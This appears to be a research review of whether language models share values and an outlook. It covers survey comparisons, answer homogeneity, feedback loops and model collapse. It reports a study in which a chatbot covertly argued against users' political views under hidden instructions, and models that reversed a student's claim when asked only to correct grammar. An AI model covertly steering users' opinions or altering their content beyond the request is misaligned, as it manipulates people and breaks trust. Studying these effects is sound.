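Most survey comparisons use the World Values Survey or the Integrated Values Survey, which adds data from a similar European study. Researchers often plot the answers on a map created by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, participation and quality of life.

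*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used this map to compare four recent models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) with 40 countries. Each model estimated how "a population of adults" would answer ten survey questions. When the prompt named no country, the models' positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that always answered at the centre would have come closer. When the prompt named the country, the average distance fell to 0.15 to 0.24.

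The models therefore represented most countries' values fairly accurately, but their default answers did not reflect the average of those countries. When the prompt named a country but no year, a model's answers best matched a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement. This is some evidence of value-lock, although the lag is years rather than decades.

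*Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey results matched the default answers of six models. The United States came first for all six, including the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, but its lead was sometimes tiny. For DeepSeek, the United States scored 0.911 and Chile 0.908.

Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed ten models on a similar map of 88 countries. All ten, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half. On the traditional-secular axis, they ranged from −1.7 (GPT-4o mini, traditional) to 4.0 (a small Qwen model, secular). Daryani and colleagues found a similar contrast in models' errors about named countries. Three of their four models overestimated self-expression and none underestimated it, but Qwen3.6-Plus erred towards secular values while the others erred slightly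 towards traditional ones. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) describes the models' common profile as Western and "secular-rationalist", but the two map studies give stronger evidence of a shared lean towards self-expression than of one towards secular values.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, makes the stronger claim that training has condensed human values into a narrow core outside the normal human range. It questioned 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. Leading models clustered together, and most differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other. Most resembled the roughly 10% of respondents who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

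That conclusion goes too far, partly because it treats a model like a population. One person interviewed many times would probably also give answers that vary less than a whole country's and lie far from most national averages. The leading models also differed considerably in their distance from the human average, from 0.54 for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.61. The average distance between people was 0.53. Zhang and colleagues also found that successive releases in the same model family had different value profiles, which is evidence against lock-in.

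### Which Europeans the models resemble

National averages hide differences within countries. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey. They chose this survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results during training. For each question, they calculated

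agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

and then averaged the results over all the questions.

Across the models, agreement was higher with richer, better-educated and less religious people. Among countries, it was highest with people in Sweden and lowest with people in Bulgaria. Among social groups, it was lowest with Muslims. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people, the differences between countries barely changed.

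The gaps were modest. Sweden and Bulgaria differed by 0.09, less than half a step per question on a five-point scale. The measure also favors midpoint answers. If people were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answered 3 would average 0.76, and one that always answered 5 would average 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7, which often chose the midpoint, had the highest overall agreement. A model can therefore score high by avoiding taking sides rather than by sharing people's views. Wightman and colleagues found that extreme answers did not explain the main patterns in the differences between groups.

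### How the way of asking changes the answers

A survey answer is useful evidence only if it does not depend too much on how the researcher asks. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated their questions with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone and in phrases such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". For each model and question, they then compared this noise with the differences between models:

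noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

The first two terms are the standard deviations of one model's answers across random seeds and across versions of the instructions. The third is the standard deviation of different models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 42% of the 117 measurable cases. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries. Most of the models were small or old, but newer ones had problems too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 reworded versions.

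But models could share an outlook even when the ratio is high. If every model gave nearly the same answer, σ_culture would be close to zero, and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. A high ratio means that the survey can't reliably tell the models apart, possibly because they lean the same way. The result casts more doubt on claims about a model's exact position than on the finding that all ten models fell in one half of the map.

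The order of the options also matters. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers changed considerably when researchers reversed the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option may look traditional with one order and secular with the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results.

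Surveys also force a model to choose when it might otherwise give both sides. In a small check cited in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 gave balanced answers in five of six cases when it could reply freely. GPT-4 is old, but newer models also avoid some survey questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer all 30 versions of Nguyen and Ahmad's questions about homosexuality and abortion, so they could not place it on the map. These questions are among those that best distinguish cultures, so the answers left after refusals are not a random sample.

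Which model appears to represent other countries better can even depend on the task. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 101 questions with those of people in a given country, measuring the distance on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's default answers were 0.34 away. Telling it that the user came from the country made almost no difference, but asking it to answer as someone from there reduced the distance to 0.31, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.27. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.29 with all three prompts, so it was closer than GPT-5.4 on the first two and further away on the third.

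Studies also disagree about how the language of a prompt affects the opinions models express. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking in a local language without naming a country moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the language of the prompt could substantially steer models towards a country's opinions. The two papers tested different models and used different measures, so neither result establishes the effect for models in general.

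Comparisons between models are more reliable than individual scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and varied the role, topic, language and randomness setting. Some scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A researcher could therefore say with some confidence that one model is more traditional than another on these scenarios, but a score of "60% traditional" would mean little without a description of the test.

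### The Artificial Hivemind experiment

Models might also share an outlook that no questionnaire covers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, selected 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. They sent each request 50 times to each of 25 models, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. A separate model then turned every answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. For two embeddings a and b, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity,

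similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

Some answers were nearly identical. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases, and two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from other companies' models, but they could not test this because companies keep the details secret.

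The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When the researchers plotted the answers in two dimensions, they saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several clustering methods found more than two groups, and the two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings.

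Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The total exceeds 100% because some answers used several metaphors. In a set of answers from the original experiment, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in only 3.3%. The "two clusters" were one very common idea and many rare ones. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so results for it overstate how repetitive models are in general.

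### What the similarity scores measure

Their second objection is to the comparison with unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time share a subject, a language and a format, so they will score much higher for similarity than a metaphor and a recipe, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by having a language model label the ideas and, separately, by grouping the embeddings. The table compares them with the original pairs, for which Jiang and colleagues had used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

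| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the original experiment | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different groups of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Passing the 0.8 threshold is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But the original pairs passed it about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition Jiang and colleagues measured is real, although the comparison with unrelated requests made it look larger.

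Another result points to partial overlap between models' answers. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If the models had been indistinguishable, those 50 answers would have come from about 22 models, as in a random set. If each model had its own set of answers, all 50 could have come from one model.

Neither paper reliably compares models with people, so the 80.5% figure shows that models favour one metaphor, but not that they favour it more than people do. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so people might choose that metaphor very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The figure is also not a fixed limit, since rewording the request reduced the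 share of answers with the most common idea.

Even a reliable comparison with humans would not show whether the metaphor reflects an outlook. Comparing time to a river usually implies an assumption about what time is, namely that it flows in one direction. But a model could use that stock image and still describe time as cyclical when asked about a calendar or a ritual. The phone-case descriptions are easier to interpret because the repeated phrases are advertising clichés that imply little about what a phone or a person is.

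### Reading answers for their assumptions

Close reading can identify such assumptions directly. Haghighi and colleagues developed the 14 questions for their four chatbots by talking with GPT-3.5 and using its replies to decide what to ask next. At least two researchers analysed the chatbots' replies independently before discussing them.

All four chatbots acknowledged at some point that their training data contained several ontologies, yet their definitions of a human all started from a biological individual. The researchers' example of an alternative is to define a human as a symbiotic being that depends on the microbes in its body. None of the chatbots used such an idea in its answers to other questions. A review that only checked whether the chatbots acknowledged other ontologies would have missed this.

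The chatbots also rarely grouped Western schools of thought under one heading, but frequently put other traditions under broad labels such as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". There were exceptions, such as Bard's and GPT-4's mentions of Asase Yaa, or Mother Earth, from the cosmology of the Akan people of West Africa. One question asked about views "outside of Western philosophy", which may have encouraged the broad grouping.

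Some replies are poor evidence of how the systems work. Replies from Bard and GPT-4 included the claim that their ontological stance changes as they receive new data, but a conversation does not update a model's parameters. The exercise also lacked human answers for comparison. Many people across many countries might start a definition of "human" with a biological individual, especially if a stranger asked without context.

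*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a newer experiment with far more answers, used ordinary requests for advice about personal dilemmas set in ten countries. It scored 840 answers from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for individualism and compared the scores with World Values Survey results. On average, all three models gave more individualist advice than the surveys would predict, especially for Nigeria. For Japan, their advice was more collectivist than the survey results, a difference the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes. The lean toward individualism was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

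This experiment tests values more than ontology. Comparing advice with survey answers is also imperfect, because people who value obedience to their parents may still advise a friend to refuse an arranged marriage. But the experiment does show that recent models can lean in the same direction outside a questionnaire.

### Shared outlook, shared style and effects of the test

Models' survey answers don't reliably predict what they write in other settings. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a benchmark whose developers gave models a values questionnaire and also asked them to respond to situations in their own words. Across 14 models, the median correlation between the two rankings of values was only 0.04. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models' answers to different questions were related in simpler, more predictable ways than people's answers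 were. Two models with similar survey averages may therefore behave differently in conversation.

The best evidence for a shared outlook is the lean towards self-expression values, which appears in models from several countries and with different sets of prompts. The individualist advice and the pattern of agreement in Europe suggest something similar. But the models' outlooks overlap only partly. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* cites a comparison by Buyl and colleagues in which the ideologies of 19 models differed systematically with the models' origin.

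The repeated advertising phrases are evidence of a shared style, and the river metaphor is a shared idea on one topic. A model's exact coordinates, its closest country and its distance from human averages depend heavily on the test. One set of answers from four old chatbots is too little to show what current models have in common on ontology.

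## Feedback between models, users and later training data

If a chatbot compares time to a river in four out of five answers, some users will probably repeat the comparison in their own essays and posts. A crawler may collect this writing, and the next model then learns from a corpus in which the comparison is slightly more common. Developers also train on people's ratings of answers, so a change in users' preferences can reach the next model without passing through the web. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this loop and calls its long-run effects on human behaviour "genuinely unknown".

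Such a feedback loop could make a temporary bias last. This would happen only if people adopt something from the model, keep it when they write or judge without the model, and pass on enough of it to change later models. Most studies test one of these steps at a time.

### A formal model of the loop

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues express the loop in equations. One chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake. In every round, each of them takes a new measurement, which contains some random error. The chatbot also learns what every user believes, and every user learns what the chatbot believes. Their confidence in their estimates therefore comes from two sources:

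chatbot's confidence = own measurements + λ₁ × (sum of all users' confidence)

user's confidence = own measurements + λ₂ × (chatbot's confidence)

The trust level λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the chatbot's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means treating it as equal to one's own. The chatbot and the users also use these weights to average their depth estimates.

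Users and chatbots can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose Ana measures a lake's depth, gets 40 metres and tells a chatbot. The chatbot later tells her that the lake is about 40 metres deep. She treats this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although it rests on her own measurement. The chatbot then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to other users, who make the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues think real systems are prone to this error, because developers treat human ratings as independent of the model and users treat chatbots as neutral third parties.

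Repeated confidence can grow or fade. If the chatbot gains one unit of confidence, each user gains λ₂ units from it, and the chatbot then takes λ₁λ₂ units back from each of the N − 1 users. After one round trip, the original unit has become

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ units.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1 and on a false value when it is greater, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the levels of trust in each direction. With N = 101 and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. Over ten round trips, a unit of confidence shrinks to 12% of its original size if trust is 0.09 each way, but grows almost sevenfold if trust is 0.11. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so above the threshold the repeated beliefs soon outweigh them.

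A "false" value here means anything other than the exact truth, so the group might settle on 40.1 metres for a lake 40 metres deep. The size of the error depends mainly on the earliest measurements. The group keeps growing more confident after its error stops shrinking, and later measurements can no longer correct the error.

### How well the assumptions hold

With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust usually falls as a group grows, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot gives all its users together the weight of a single person, λ₁ equals 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires λ₂ > 1, meaning that users trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. The paper does not estimate either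 trust level for a real chatbot, so it does not establish whether current systems are above the threshold.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a "trust trap", in which users come to trust an assistant that matches their preferences, so they rely on it more. This gives the assistant more influence, which ties users to the preferences it learned earlier.

The equations leave out conversations between users. Adding them in the same form makes lock-in easier, because people can then double count one another's beliefs too. If each user gives other users a total trust of s, the condition for lock-in becomes

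s + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

In the example with trust of 0.09 each way, a total trust of 0.2 between users would push the group over the threshold (0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01). But people who talk to one another also contribute new ideas. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, cites work by Shiiku and colleagues in which AI-only groups started with more variety but lost it over successive rounds. Mixed groups of people and AI kept their variety longest.

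In the equations, everyone takes a new measurement in every round, but above the threshold this independent evidence is not enough. It would help more if models could distinguish new evidence from repetition. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to discount reports derived from earlier ones, then placed them in a simulated loop. Each of three rounds added one AI-derived report and up to three human repetitions of it, none of which contained new information. The training reduced drift and two related errors by an average of 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. The experiment used a formula to simulate the people, so it does not show how real users would respond.

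A group estimating the depth of a lake can converge on a true or a false answer. The equations can also illustrate how a group's views on values and ontology might converge, but the distinction between a true and a false end point no longer applies, because no measurement can settle a question such as whether a tree includes its roots.

### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people who held beliefs about a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. It also played an authority that they consulted in every round. The authority got its views from the group, but the prompts described it as an expert. There were four topics:

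- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, a US court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court

On all four topics, beliefs became less varied and the group ended near one extreme. Beliefs about Ginsburg, measured from 0 to 1, started in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

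The instructions made this outcome more likely by limiting each belief to fewer than ten words, ruling out the reply that an issue is complex and requiring an "unambiguous stance". The simulated people also received no new evidence, and one model played all of them. Models that play many survey respondents already give less varied answers than real people. The simulation therefore shows that copies of a model can converge in this way, but it is weak evidence that people would.

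For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations, in which 167,062 people used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over the course of a year. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and the researchers arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. For two concepts u and v picked at random from users' messages, they calculated

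diversity = 1 − log E[ |T| / |B(u, v)| ] / log |T|.

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |B(u, v)| is the number on the smallest branch that contains both u and v, and E is the average over all pairs. Diversity is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

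Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of the models. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sharp bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version contributed. The trend turned downward at all three updates, although other measures of diversity gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 update.

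A stricter test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the date, their language and several other factors. All six versions of the test pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the version with the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

Even a clear result would not have demonstrated the whole feedback loop. A new version might change what people ask because it refuses more requests or writes better code, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped and call for randomized experiments.

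### What AI suggestions do to people's writing

Researchers have run experiments on how models influence people. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

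The average embedding similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts within each country also became more alike. The suggestions brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing. Both effects are small, but the larger shift among Indians fits the concern about dominant groups.

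A classifier correctly guessed the writer's country for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of texts written with them. For the emails, which contain few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

The descriptions also lost detail. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, called it "a time filled with happiness and warmth", with family gatherings, new clothes and gifts. This difference is closer to a difference in ontology than most of the results are, because worship and a family party are different kinds of event.

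People's choice of topic changed less. The model always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but only 5 of the 36 Indians who had suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of the 24 without them. Of those with suggestions, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

Models can also change text that a person has already written. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models use an expert's feedback to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. People who revised their own essays made small changes in varied directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do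 not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, a small Claude model reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among people who let the model write much of the text, neutral essays were nearly 70% more common. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

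### When variety survives or grows

The effect of AI assistance on variety depends partly on when people use the model. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an AI assistant shift from producing ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on its ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied metaphors and found that AI assistance reduced the variety of a group's work mainly when the model supplied the ideas. When people still came up with the ideas, a linguistically diverse group kept its advantage in variety.

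That fits an older finding by Doshi and Hauser, summarized in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) varied the personas that supplied the ideas and found no loss of variety. Stories by people who received one plot idea were even more varied than those by people working alone. The study was smaller than Doshi and Hauser's, and the paper describes the result as a proof of concept.

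*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found that, even without such a remedy, groups that saw many AI-generated ideas submitted a more varied collection than groups that saw none. This held whether or not the researchers revealed where the ideas came from. A model can therefore make a group's ideas more varied if its suggestions differ from what people would have thought of anyway. The risk of homogenization is greater when everyone receives nearly the same suggestion, as the Indian writers did with Christmas.

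### Words that spread into speech

Unscripted speech is a better test than AI-assisted writing of whether people adopt a chatbot's vocabulary, because speakers cannot paste in its words. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. They compared the frequency of words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do with a forecast based on words it uses about as often as people do.

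About a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than forecast. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the rise was statistically credible for only 13. The researchers found no comparable change when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release.

An experiment with 496 people supports a causal explanation. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

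The later history of "delve" is evidence against lock-in. The word became well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models use it less. In the last six months of the data, ending in April 2026, it appeared in 15% fewer science and technology episodes than forecast, though other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their forecasts. People can avoid a word once they recognize where it came from, but an assumption about what a person or a festival is would be harder to notice.

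### Effects on opinions

Opinions seem harder to change than vocabulary unless the chatbot argues its case openly. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one randomly chosen group got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks later, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation that openly argued against participants' views moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

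The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to make its hidden arguments. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the site, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. A model can convey a background assumption without such an opportunity, for example by treating people as separate individuals in advice about work, health or family. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about covert campaigns on one policy but weaker evidence about the slow spread of a worldview.

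Users can also influence a chatbot more than it influences them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people discuss controversial topics, most of them with a chatbot that took its own position. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved considerably towards theirs, especially when it had personal information about them. This would tend to preserve differences between users, though each might hear less disagreement.

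Other experiments found larger effects on people. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that opinions shifted in voice conversations even when the chatbot had no instructions to persuade. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased. Qiu and colleagues cite such research to support their hypothesis but regard laboratory tasks such as sorting images as unlike everyday AI use.

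Changing people's opinions does not necessarily bring them closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how 4,088 conversations with six models changed Americans' views and compared the changes with those from deliberative polls, in which people discuss policies in organized groups. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the conversations did.

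### How model-written data loses rare content

Models can also influence later models directly, through the model-written pages in web crawls. This is the route to model collapse, which starts with the loss of rare content. (Deliberately training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, bypasses the web entirely.)

Chance alone can remove a rare phrase from later training data. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in a million and a model has learned its frequency perfectly. If the model writes a million texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case a later model trained only on those texts cannot learn it. Common phrases are very unlikely to disappear this way, so the losses are concentrated among rare ones.

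Real models make the problem worse when they write rare phrases less often than those phrases appear in their training data. The table shows what happens to a phrase that initially appears in 1% of texts if every model writes it half as often as it appeared in that model's training data. The numbers are invented to illustrate how much the result depends on what else goes into the corpus.

| How developers build each new corpus | After 1 model | After 5 models | After 20 models |
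|---|---|---|---|
| Only text by the latest model | 0.50% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| All earlier text, plus an equal-sized batch from each new model | 0.75% | 0.45% | 0.24% |
| 20% new human text, 80% text by the latest model | 0.60% | 0.34% | 0.33% |
| 50% new human text, 50% text by the latest model | 0.75% | 0.67% | 0.67% |

Each batch in the second row is as large as the original corpus. Keeping the earlier text slows the decline but does not stop it, because human writing makes up a shrinking share of the total. A constant share of new human text stops the decline at a level that depends on that share. If h is the share of human text, p is how often the phrase occurs in it, and r is the fraction of the phrase's frequency that each model preserves, the phrase settles at

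h · p / (1 − (1 − h) · r).

With h = 0.2, p = 1% and r = 0.5, this gives 0.33%. Human text keeps the phrase from disappearing but does not bring it back to 1%.

The calculation assumes that people keep using the phrase as often as before. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference point, because people now pick up habits from models. If people also came to use the phrase half as often, p would fall to 0.5% and the phrase's frequency would settle at 0.17%.

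Developers can avoid that problem by using text from before ChatGPT's release, which remains in Common Crawl's archives. But the more they rely on old text, the more they bring back value-lock, in which models preserve outdated attitudes. To train models on newer language without another model's influence, they need recent writing by people, which is becoming harder to identify.

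## How far further training can change a model's values

A preference that a model learns in training is not necessarily permanent. Developers can write a prompt to counteract it, fine-tune the model, continue pretraining on different text, or pretrain a new model. The costs of these options vary enormously.

The table below gives rough costs for a model of about 7 billion parameters, based on two experiments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models on survey answers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models on different kinds of text about AI. Each of their full runs used 550 billion tokens and took about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time. The other rows assume the same time per token. The prices assume $2 an hour, the rate that Olmo 3's published cost implies.

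| Method | Training text | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | None | No training cost |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Up to 2,500 short examples, three times over | Under an hour | A few dollars at most |
| Continued pretraining | 1 billion tokens, plus 4 billion to repeat SFT | About 180 hours | About $360 |
| Pretraining again | 550 billion tokens, plus 4 billion to repeat SFT | About 20,000 hours | About $40,000 |

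Continued pretraining comes before post-training, so developers have to repeat the post-training, which in this example costs more than the continued pretraining. The estimates leave out staff, failed attempts, preference optimization and producing new training documents. All the training costs would be far higher for the largest commercial models, though their ranking would probably be the same. A prompt also has a running cost. A 50-token instruction sent with 100 million requests adds 5 billion tokens to process, although processing a token costs less than training on it.

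### Training on mixed opinions

Liu and colleagues used Pew survey questions that had different majority answers in two groups of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people who had at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104).

They set half of the questions aside and produced 25 reworded versions of each of the others for training. They then made 11 versions of the training data, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. With these, they trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways:

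- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to the same prompt, eight here. Training makes the answers that score above their average more likely. In the main experiment, the stages before the last used evenly balanced data.

To measure which group a model resembled, the researchers calculated

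agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that it matched both groups equally often. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, then

amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5,

amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5.

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions and the Republican answer to 15. Its agreement is 0.85 and its amplification is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

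On average, all five sequences amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered in different words, and 44 of the 45 combinations of sequence, model and type of group did so. On the questions that the researchers had set aside, models still leaned towards the more common group, but usually by less than the training data did.

Part of the amplification arises because Liu and colleagues counted only the most probable answer. A model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would rank the majority answer first every time and score 1. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five sequences, most for SFT alone, but did not disappear.

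Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering followed the training mixture much more closely. They still agreed more with a group when it made up more of the data, so reasoning reduced the exaggeration but did not stop the models from learning a preference.

### Reversing a preference

For the reversal tests, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama different party preferences, so that their agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on every mixture of answers, and did the same with Qwen and OLMo. The table shows how many of the 11 copies did not return to equal agreement, whichever mixture the last stage used. It also shows the average amplification from the main experiment.

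| Sequence | Amplification (points) | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the reversal test) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17 | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, GRPO | 9 | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 13 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

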